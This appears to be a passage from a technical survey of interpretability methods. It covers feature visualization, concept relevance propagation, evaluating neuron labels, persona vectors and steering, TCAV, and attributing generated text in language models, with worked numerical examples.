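No version gave any of these labels to a picture of something else. Leino and colleagues tried many numbers of units and reported the best, so part of the improvement over the full network may come from that search. The search is less likely to explain the gap between influence and activation. Experts built by influence could match the full network with as little as 1% of the layer, whereas those built by activation needed at least half of it and recognized nothing when they kept about 1%.

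A unit's effect on the answer depends on both its activity and its outgoing connections, but ranking units by activity leaves out the connections. For example, a unit that responds to metal edges could be strongly active on every picture of a chainsaw but contribute just as much to the scores of a dozen other tools. Such units would take up room in a small expert without helping it recognize chainsaws.

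The experts are less useful for explaining why the full network misses 86% of chainsaws. Setting the other units to zero also removes their support for rival classes. A good expert therefore shows that a few units carry enough information to recognize the class, but the full network may still base its decision on something else.

### Images that maximize a unit

Attribution explains a unit's activity on a given picture. One can also search for the picture that would activate the unit most. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, computes the slope of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Gradient-based attribution uses the same slopes. In the small example, with $a^2 + b^2$ fixed, maximizing $h$ leads to $a = 3b$, and maximizing the output leads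 to $b = 7a$.

As in attribution, someone has to choose a target, in this case the number to maximize. It can be the activation of one neuron at one position, a whole channel, the sum of squares over a layer (which produces the "DeepDream" pictures), or the logit or probability of a class. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits than from probabilities. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to push down the other classes, which need not make the picture look more like the chosen class. Their alternative hypothesis is that softmax is harder to optimize through. They tried a reformulation that is usually easier to optimize, but it worked no better, which is some evidence against that hypothesis. They add that probabilities can be a principled choice when a generative model keeps the image realistic.

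Without such a constraint, the procedure produces noise that activates the unit strongly but has no recognizable content. Penalizing fine detail or shifting the image slightly at each step helps. Using a learned model of real pictures gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the image come from the network being explained and which come from the learned model.

A single image can also suggest too narrow a label. An image generated to activate one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated a set of images that were also optimized to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon of similar color and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no simple label covers.

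### A class explanation restricted to one unit

A synthesized image shows what a unit responds to and leaves open whether any prediction depends on it. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, connect the two by sending the credit for a class back through chosen units only. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the relevance $R_j$ of each unit $j$ among the units $i$ below it in proportion to what each contributed. Concept relevance propagation adds one factor:

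$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot \mathbf{1}[j \in \theta]\cdot R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions, and $\theta$ is the set of units to keep. The factor is 1 for units in $\theta$ and 0 for the layer's other units. If $\theta$ contains only the channel for fur, the heatmap for "dog" shows where fur counted toward "dog". In the small example, keeping only $h$ leaves 0.4 of the output's credit, which splits into 0.3 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, the same values as the conductances.

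For a single neuron, the formula rescales the neuron's own explanation by $R_j$, so the heatmap keeps the same shape and the class determines only its magnitude and sign. A channel, however, contains one neuron for each position in the image. The class gives these neurons different weights, so the heatmap can cover a different area than the channel's activity does.

Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in a VGG-16 network that all responded to buttons. On a picture of a remote control, the two that represent round buttons received positive relevance for "remote control", and one that represents keyboard layouts received negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs for "laptop" were nearly reversed. The fourth, channel 446, was active on both pictures but had little or no relevance to either class, though it was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four because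 they respond to similar things would have discarded a distinction the network relies on.

They also choose example pictures for a channel by relevance instead of activation. In one photograph of a safe, a watermark contributed to the class score. The most activating examples suggested that the channels involved detected white strokes, while the most relevant ones showed written characters. One of these channels, number 361, helped the network recognize several other classes whose pictures had watermarks, including "whistle" and "mop". It also helped the network recognize puma whiskers and spiderwebs, so deleting it to stop the network from using watermarks could damage legitimate predictions.

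In a user study with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border had affected a classifier's predictions. Those who saw explanations from concept relevance propagation were right in 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it hadn't. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% with Integrated Gradients, which is close to guessing. Participants nevertheless rated the concept relevance propagation explanations as the least clear, and those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident.

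### Two labels for a unit in a language model

Language models have so many units that researchers use other language models to label them, usually from the texts that activate each unit most. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared these labels with labels based on the tokens each unit promotes. One unit was active on sentences about business and competition and promoted the concept of war. Only the two labels together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

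Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 SAE latents by hand. The two labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for 13 they had no clear relation. Input labels were better at predicting which texts would activate a unit, but generally worse at predicting what the model would write when someone artificially raised the unit's activation. Combining input and output evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

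This matters to anyone who wants to steer a model by changing a unit. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate the latent match the tokens its direction promotes. The output score measures how much raising the latent makes the model produce those promoted tokens. Few latents scored high on both. In Gemma-2, input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late ones.

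A latent in layer 8 for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Raising its activation moderately had no visible effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Raising a latent in layer 22 with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 made the model write coherently about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times better. On the AxBench benchmark, their filtered latents scored 0.55 and 0.47 at two layers, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in the benchmark's original results. But their setup scored 0.29 and 0.39 without the filter, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain.

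The causes of a unit's activity may lie outside the text that a labeler focuses on. *ADAG* measured how much of a neuron's input attribution in Llama 3.1 8B falls on the eight preceding tokens, and found that these tokens explained the neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. It also found that neurons with similar input attributions often push the output in opposite directions.

### When to trust a label

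Suppose a unit is active on pictures of pets. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, to show how the score of a label depends on the way one calculates it:

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
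| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing people only the pictures that activate a unit and asking whether the label fits is the same as using the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". In the second column, "dog" does as well as "pet". The right label, "pet", does better than both only in the last column.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for measures of how well a label fits a unit. Both start with the correct label for a unit and the examples marked as fitting it. The first check unmarks a random half of those examples, and the second marks random other examples until twice as many are marked. A reliable measure should fall in both cases, and to pass, it must do so for more than 90% of units. Only 5 of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 score, overlap divided by union,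 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The failures mostly came from rare concepts. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand, a measure such as accuracy depends almost entirely on inputs where the unit is inactive and the label doesn't apply.

A popular shortcut also failed. It calculates the correlation on a sample split evenly between the unit's strongest activations and random inputs. Such a sample contains too few inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive, so neuron labels with high published scores may be much too broad.

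Units that respond to several unrelated things cause the opposite problem. The label "cats" is too narrow for the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, but it would do well on any test that generates pictures of cats and checks that the unit becomes active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test of input labels works the same way. It only requires that generated sentences matching the label activate the unit more than neutral ones do, so a label can pass while missing most of what activates the unit.

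A hidden unit's strongest activations can also hide its other meanings. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that the top activations of neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as interpretable as those of transcoder features, which researchers train partly to avoid mixed meanings. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse, and a neuron's weaker activations formed several coherent clusters. A label based on the top examples may therefore be accurate when the unit is strongly active but wrong on an ordinary input.

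Their data also contain an example of a misleading score. They searched for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases and found ones with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. Yet almost none of these neurons had the phrase in the text that activated them most, while 76% of the transcoder features did. The area under the ROC curve is one of the measures that fail Oikarinen and colleagues' checks.

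Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, and the checks cover only what activates a unit. To trust a label such as "pets", one would want to see that the unit is active on most pets and inactive on most other things, and that its weak activations also involve pets. If the label is supposed to explain an answer, one would also need to change the unit and see whether the answer changes as the label suggests.

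An explanation of a model's behavior can usefully credit a hidden unit that has no good label. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used attribution, without needing labels, to pick about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that almost fully account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Mixed meanings cause more trouble when the unit is the thing being explained. An explanation of the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars can correctly point to a car's hood in one picture, but it doesn't show whether the later layers treat the unit's activity as evidence of a car or of a cat.

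## Directions that stand for a concept or trait

Researchers usually find a hidden unit first and then look for a word that fits it. With a direction, they can start from a word, such as "striped" or "toxic", and look for a vector that tracks it, though the vector they find may not match the word.

### How a direction becomes a target

Let $a(x)$ be the activations that some layer computes for the input $x$, either at one token or averaged over several, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. The target is the projection

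$$s(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

Any of the usual methods can divide the credit for this number. Gradient times input, for example, gives input $i$ the score

$$x_i \sum_k v_k \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i},$$

which is a weighted sum of its scores for the layer's units. Nothing after the chosen layer enters the formula. Two networks that are identical up to that layer therefore get the same explanation, even if one uses the direction to choose its answer and the other ignores it.

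Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use a direction that stands for a concept to explain image networks that have no classifier. They average the final activations for a few example pictures, say ten of dogs, and take the dot product of this average with the activations for a new picture. The gradient of this dot product gives a heatmap for "dog".

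For language models, *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides a projection among the tokens of the prompt. It splits the activations into a sum of parts, one for each token, and carries the parts through the network separately, keeping the attention patterns and neuron activations at their original values. At the chosen layer the parts add up to $a(x)$, so their dot products with $v$ add up to the projection.

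Hong and colleagues tested this on questions accompanied by false information. They trained a linear probe to detect untruthful activations, traced its direction back to the prompt and masked the tokens that contributed most. On one set of factual prompts, the false information lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61% to 3%, and masking raised it to 59%. An earlier method, which scores each token by its own activations, reached only 16% with the same number of masked tokens, although it did better for two Qwen2 models on another dataset. The trace evidently found misleading words, but removing false statements should help however one finds them, so the result doesn't show that this direction caused the models' errors.

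### Three ways to find the vector

The simplest method is to subtract averages. Collect inputs with and without the concept, and take

$$v = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}},$$

rescaled to length 1 if necessary. No other vector of the same length separates the average projections of the two groups by more. However, the size of this gap is one of the measures that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks, so a large gap is weak evidence that the label is neither too broad nor too narrow.

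Subtracting averages also assumes that the groups differ only in the concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took two precautions against other differences. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and subtracted the average activations over all emotions from the average for each one. They then removed from the results the components along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text.

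A linear probe finds the weights that best separate examples with the concept from examples without it, and it may give weight to units unrelated to the concept. Suppose one unit equals $c + n$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise, and a second unit equals $n$. The two groups' averages differ only in the first unit, so subtracting them gives the direction $(1, 0)$, whose projection is $c + n$. A probe can predict the concept more accurately with weights proportional to $(1, -1)$, which cancel the noise, but an explanation of its projection then also depends on whatever drives the second unit.

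With an SAE, researchers have to choose a latent after training, for instance by its correlation with a label or its effect on the probability of a completion. This assumes that the concept has its own latent, but an SAE may spread it over several. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which researchers usually add when they steer. The encoder vector may fit the concept while the decoder vector has little effect, as with Arad and colleagues' latent for "primary".

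Different methods can produce very different vectors for the same concept. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They built one direction by subtracting average activations. They built another by subtracting the unembedding vectors of words that typically open confident answers, such as "The", from those of words that typically open cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Both directions separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Explanations of the projections onto these two directions could therefore attribute them to different words in the same question.

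### TCAV: how a class score changes along a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked the reverse question of how much a class score depends on a concept. In their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the class logit is the target and the direction receives the credit. To test whether an image network uses stripes to recognize zebras, one would:

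1. Collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and train a linear probe to separate their activations at some layer. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward "striped".
2. Calculate the slope of the zebra logit along $v$ for every picture of a zebra. If $h$ is the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into the logit, the slope is
$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h\big(a(x) + \varepsilon v\big) - h\big(a(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v.$$
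3. Report the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

A score of 0.9 means that a small push toward "striped" would raise the zebra logit on 90% of the pictures. The score doesn't measure how much the logit would rise, so a concept can score 0.9 even if its effect is tiny.

Any collection of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, each time contrasting the concept's pictures with a different random set. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if positive and negative slopes were equally common. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras.

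They also tested TCAV on a task where they could check the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, some of which were wrong. They then measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing its accuracy on pictures without them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

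The t-test helps to rule out accidental directions, but a vector can still include things that accompany its concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. A vector for "striped" might also include strong black-and-white contrast, which could raise the zebra logit by itself. TCAV also depends on the arbitrary part of the logit, which would cancel in the difference between the "zebra" and "horse" logits.

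### Persona vectors

In language models, the concept can be a trait of the model's answers, such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a standard way of finding directions for such traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. The recipe, which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Steering at the Source*, subtracts averages over sampled answers:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. Also write 20 questions that could bring the trait out. For "evil", one question asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash.
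2. Have the model answer every question under every prompt, which gives 200 answers.
3. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and discard answers that don't match their prompt. The usual cutoff is 50.
4. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer and then over all the answers in each group. Subtract the group average without the trait from the one with it.
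5. Add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answers new questions, and check whether the trait scores rise.

The filter matters because a prompt may fail to produce the trait. When Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to early versions of OLMo-3-7B in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they also had to discard incoherent answers. They could extract working vectors from a version that had completed 0.22% of pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the recipe for 240 traits. Other researchers use persona vectors to filter training data.

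We can explain a persona vector by dividing credit for it among a model's components. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so Izawa and colleagues wrote the trait vector $f$ for that output as a sum of parts $f_i$, one for each head. They scored head $i$ by $f_i \cdot f$, and these scores add up to $f \cdot f$. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in a single layer scored much higher than the rest for all six traits they studied. Steering through those heads alone strengthened the traits and reduced the text's coherence less than the usual method did, so the high-scoring heads do matter for behavior.

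How well a projection predicts a trait depends on the trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had a language model write system prompts asking for eight traits at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They gave these prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and projected the activations at each prompt's last token onto the trait's persona vector. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variance in the projections for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. The figure was about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination.

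These figures are probably optimistic, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best average fit on the same prompts. They also compared the projections with the level requested in each prompt, not with the model's answers. Shorter prompts also tended to produce larger projections than longer prompts with the same meaning.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared projections with the choices Claude Sonnet 4.5 made between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64. They converted the choices into a rating for each activity, as in chess. Across the activities, ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with projections onto the "blissful" direction and −0.74 with projections onto the "hostile" direction.

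### Predicting a behavior without causing it

Correlations like these don't show that the model uses the direction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example of the problem. Two activations are equal on every input, but the output depends only on the second. Suppose that both are 1 when a trait is present and 0 when it is absent, and compare four directions:

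| Direction | Gap between projections with and without the trait | Change in output per unit of steering |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| $(-1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ | 0 | 0.71 |

The first direction predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it, while the last direction affects the output but does not predict it at all. Observing more inputs would not distinguish predictive directions from causal ones, because no input changes one activation without the other.

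Guo and colleagues measured this gap in four language models, using an SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding small numbers. They selected latents with a statistical test on 7,063 prompts and took their measurements on 1,755 others, comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length. For each latent they calculated two slopes:

- The probe coefficient is the slope from a regression, across prompts, of the right answer's log-probability on the projection onto the latent's direction.
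- The intervention effect is the average slope of the log-probability when someone adds the direction to the activations. This is the same kind of derivative as in TCAV, but averaged with its size intact.

As a second test, they switched off one latent at a time and checked whether each slope had correctly predicted if the answer would become more or less likely.

| Model | Selected latents | Intervention effect as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Correct sign from the gradient | Correct sign from the probe |
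|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

Steering in small steps changed the output almost exactly as the gradient predicted, so it was the probe coefficients that were misleading. Guo and colleagues prove that the discrepancy has three sources. The output may depend nonlinearly on the projection, so that a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the one at each prompt. The projection may correlate with other activations that the intervention doesn't change, as in the minimal example. And when researchers switch off a latent, the size of the change can vary across prompts with the model's sensitivity to it.

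The probe's scores for the sign are low partly because it read only the last token of the prompt. Many latents were active only at earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change for them, which counted as an error. More generally, a regression on one latent also picks up the influence of whatever varies with it. A ratio of 3% therefore means that the coefficient greatly overstates the latent's effect, though the latent may still matter.

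The study is also limited to one layer per model and very few latents for Llama, with at most eleven prompts in each comparison group. The slopes are local. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's highest observed activation, the slope was off by more than half for most latents. All the outputs were short answers known in advance, so the size of the gap for a trait such as flattery is still unknown.

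Adding or subtracting a predictive direction can have the opposite effect from the one expected. The direction that Galeone and colleagues built from average activations separates real from invented entities perfectly, but when they added it, Gemma-2-2B declined fewer questions about invented entities and made up more answers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a similar result in a small language model that was often wrong about repeated words. A linear decoder could tell from the activations whether a word was a repeat. Subtracting the decoder's direction, a plausible cause of the errors, lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%.

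### What steering can settle

Researchers who use persona vectors can reply that their method already includes steering, so a direction that only predicts would fail the last step. This is a good reply, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise treats prediction and steering together as a stronger test than either alone. Some directions pass both tests, as Sofroniew and colleagues found when they steered a model with emotion directions while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the projection had predicted the ratings.

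Answer format is an even clearer case. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma-2-2B always added markers that display the data as code. Galeone and colleagues found a single direction they could use to predict whether the markers would appear. Adding enough of this direction removed the markers from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did so.

A failed steering test is harder to interpret. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) used a probe to find a direction for a grammatical relation, which makes Mary the person leaving in "Mary promised John to leave". Steering along that direction changed nothing at any strength, but copying whole activations from one prompt to another at some layers changed the answers. The model was using information in those layers that the probe's direction missed.

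Steering can also fail because the model already expresses the trait about as strongly as it can. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extracted persona vectors for 53 traits in two models. Nine concerned working on tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented. All nine scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering, and the strongest steering added an average of only 4 points in one model and 2 in the other. For traits like these, subtracting the vector would be more informative than adding it.

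Many vectors can steer the same trait, so successful steering doesn't single out one of them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their earliest vectors could still steer the finished chat model, despite having a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Zeng and colleagues also cite a proof that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable. This is a particular problem for attribution because the explanation depends on $v$. In the minimal example, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ both steer the output, but inputs that drive the first activation receive credit only when $v$ is the second vector.

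Steering may also push activations further than any ordinary prompt would. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering made the text incoherent while scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, barely changed. A change in behavior at such strengths shows that the direction can affect the output, but the direction may contribute little to the model's answers without steering.

### From a representation to an action

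An explanation of the projection $v \cdot a(x)$ in a middle layer accounts for how the model came to represent something, but it may not explain what the model does. For example, Palit and colleagues switched off toxicity features without changing any predicted tokens. Explaining an action also requires showing how the projection affects the output.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) calculates such a link. Let $s$ be the strength with which researchers add a direction, $A_j$ the activation of a later feature and $L$ the output they want to explain. As with conductance, the contribution of each feature is a product of two slopes, one for its response to the direction and one for its effect on the output:

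$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_j}.$$

Only some of the features with the largest first slopes also had the largest second slopes. For example, later layers may cancel the effect of a feature that responds strongly to the direction.

The same multiplication can give the effect that a word in the prompt has on an answer through a direction. Suppose an insult in the harassment complaint contributes 3 to the toxicity projection, and each unit of toxicity raises the logit of "removed" minus that of "ignored" by 0.02. Through this direction, the insult adds only about 0.06 to the difference. If each unit raised the difference by 0.5 instead, the insult would add 1.5, although its contribution to the toxicity projection would still be 3.

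These products are estimates from slopes, and activation patching can check them without pushing the direction to unnatural strengths. A researcher replaces the insult with a neutral word and runs the model again, resetting only the toxicity projection to its original value. If the original answer returns, the direction can carry the insult's effect. If it doesn't, the insult probably acts mainly through something else, or the vector misses part of what the model uses. For a trait such as flattery, the researcher would have to repeat the test on many prompts and judge complete answers, because the logit of a single next word is a poor measure of whether a reply flatters the user.

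## Generated text and repeated behavior

Whether a reply flatters the user or recommends a dangerous dose depends on many tokens, and a language model produces them one at a time. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Any factor can be the target. So can the whole product, or the chance that the model writes some answer of the same kind in other words. The credited parts are also harder to choose than for a classifier, because each token is an output when the model writes it and an input from then on.

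### The attribution contract

Nguyen proposes that every explanation of generated text come with an attribution contract, which specifies five choices whose initials spell SCOPE. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and someone wants to know which words of the prompt explain "noir":

| Choice | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The quantity to explain | Log-probability |
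| Conditioning | What stays fixed | "Le chien est" |
| Output | The text that the score belongs to | "noir" |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Eligible features | What may receive credit | The words of the prompt |

With this contract, most of the credit goes to "black". If the French words before "noir" are also eligible, they receive most of the credit, because "Le chien est" is a strong clue to what kind of word comes next. Under a third contract, the output is the whole French sentence and only the prompt can receive credit. The model, the text and the attribution method are the same in all three cases.

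Nguyen again applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE on the 120 questions from the comparison of logits and probabilities, this time to measure how much credit goes to the model's own words. When every earlier token was eligible, the answer tokens already written received 29% of the credit on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, which carry no content.

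Nguyen then held the answer tokens fixed by setting their baseline to their real values, which gives them a score of exactly zero. This also reordered the prompt tokens. The old and new orders had a rank correlation of 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same. Deleting the answer tokens from the first explanation therefore doesn't produce the second. The percentages come from answers of at most 16 tokens and could be quite different for long ones.

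Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt didn't matter because an explanation credits the model's own words. For example, when a summary contains an invented fact, an explanation of the invented word may give most of the credit to the words just before it, but the source document could still have caused the error. To check, one can hold the earlier words of the summary fixed and divide the credit among the document's sentences.

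Holding earlier words fixed misses part of the prompt's effect, because the prompt also influenced those words. The numbers below are invented. Each is the drop in a French token's log-probability when one word is removed from the request "Translate to French: The dog is black" and the earlier French tokens stay fixed.

| Word removed | "Le" | "chien" | "est" | "noir" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
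| "French" | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| "dog" | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| "black" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The word "French" in the prompt has little effect on the probability of "noir", since a model that has already written "Le chien est" will probably continue in French anyway. But without "French" in the prompt, the model probably would not have started with "Le". The log-probability of the whole answer includes the effect on "Le" because it is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

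### Testing an explanation on the same target

To check an explanation, researchers usually remove the features with the highest scores and observe the output. Nguyen's rule is to remove only eligible features, keep everything else fixed, and recompute the contract's own score for the original text. Letting the model write a new answer instead tests whether the text changes, rather than how much the score changes. If removing a word lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always picks the likeliest token still writes "noir", and the test shows no effect. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.48 and another word overtakes it, the test shows a complete change.

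The conditioning can include decisions inside the model, such as OLMoE's selection of subnetworks for each token. When Nguyen held this selection fixed along the integration path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the target fell from 47% to 17%. However, the gap was only weakly correlated (−0.26) with whether an explanation passed the removal test, so a large gap is a poor reason to discard a ranking.

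A masked diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds instead of generating text from left to right, so there is no fixed "next token". One can still attribute its final text to the prompt, but one can also attribute it to the rounds. To test the second kind of explanation, one would change a round and run the later ones again.

### Turning a whole answer into a number

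The most direct target for a whole answer is its log-probability. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain it by dividing the credit among the sentences of a document that the model has read. They remove random sets of sentences, compute the probability $f$ of the original answer each time, and fit a linear model:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

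Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is still present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, but one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests measures the drop in log-probability when the top sentences are removed. The two measures are almost equal for long answers, because their total probability is so small. For example, an answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.000014. The measures differ when an answer is short and the model gives it a probability close to 1. A second test compares only the predicted and actual order of the effects, which is the same for probability, log-probability and log-odds.

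The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues looks for sentences that caused the answer, whether or not they support it. A sentence that the model misread can therefore get a high score, which helps in finding the source of an error. The method can also explain one statement from a longer answer while holding the preceding text fixed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses the probability of the complete response, but assigns credit to individual prompt tokens.

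Whole-answer probability can also be used to explain what an AI agent does after a long series of steps. One baseline in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reveals the steps in order and credits each with the resulting rise in the log-probability of the behavior. These credits add up to the total rise, but they depend on the order of the steps. If two steps contain the same information, the earlier one gets almost all the credit.

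A drawback of log-probability is that it applies only to one exact wording. Removing a prompt sentence that affects only the tone can make the original wording much less likely, even though the content of the answer stays the same. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several measures, which it calls scalarizers, including log-probability averaged over the answer's tokens. For a given answer, the average ranks the parts of the prompt in the same order as the sum, because the answer's length is constant, but it makes answers of different lengths easier to compare.

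The other scalarizers need only the model's output text. After the prompt is changed, the model writes a new answer, and a second model compares it with the original. One scalarizer measures the similarity between vectors representing the two answers. BERTScore compares the answers token by token, BARTScore measures how likely a second language model is to produce the original answer from the new one, and an inference model estimates whether one answer implies the other.

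All these scores depend on what the second model counts as similar. "Take two tablets a day" shares more words with "Take ten tablets a day" than with "Your daily dose is two tablets", so a score based on wording could give little credit to the sentence in the prompt that determined the dose. A language model that judges whether the dose has changed would avoid this problem, but its mistakes would become part of the score being explained.

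In experiments on summarization and question answering, explanations of log-probability clearly differed from explanations of the text-based scores. For summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked text and measured the effect with different scores. In two of the three comparisons, the best explanations were generally those computed for the score used in the test, which supports Nguyen's rule. Explanations of log-probability did well in all three, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probability when it is available.

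However, when 88 people who work with language models compared explanations of summaries, they rated those based on BERTScore as more faithful than those based on log-probability. These ratings are evidence of how convincing the explanations looked, since the participants could not observe what the model had used. The models in these experiments were also small by current standards, with at most 20 billion parameters.

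### First tokens and written answers

Asking a multiple-choice question and explaining the first token, say "B", avoids the problem only if that token matches the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answer that the model wrote out with the option letter that had the highest first-token probability. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on up to 66% of opinion questions. On the knowledge test MMLU, they differed on 51% of questions for this model and 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

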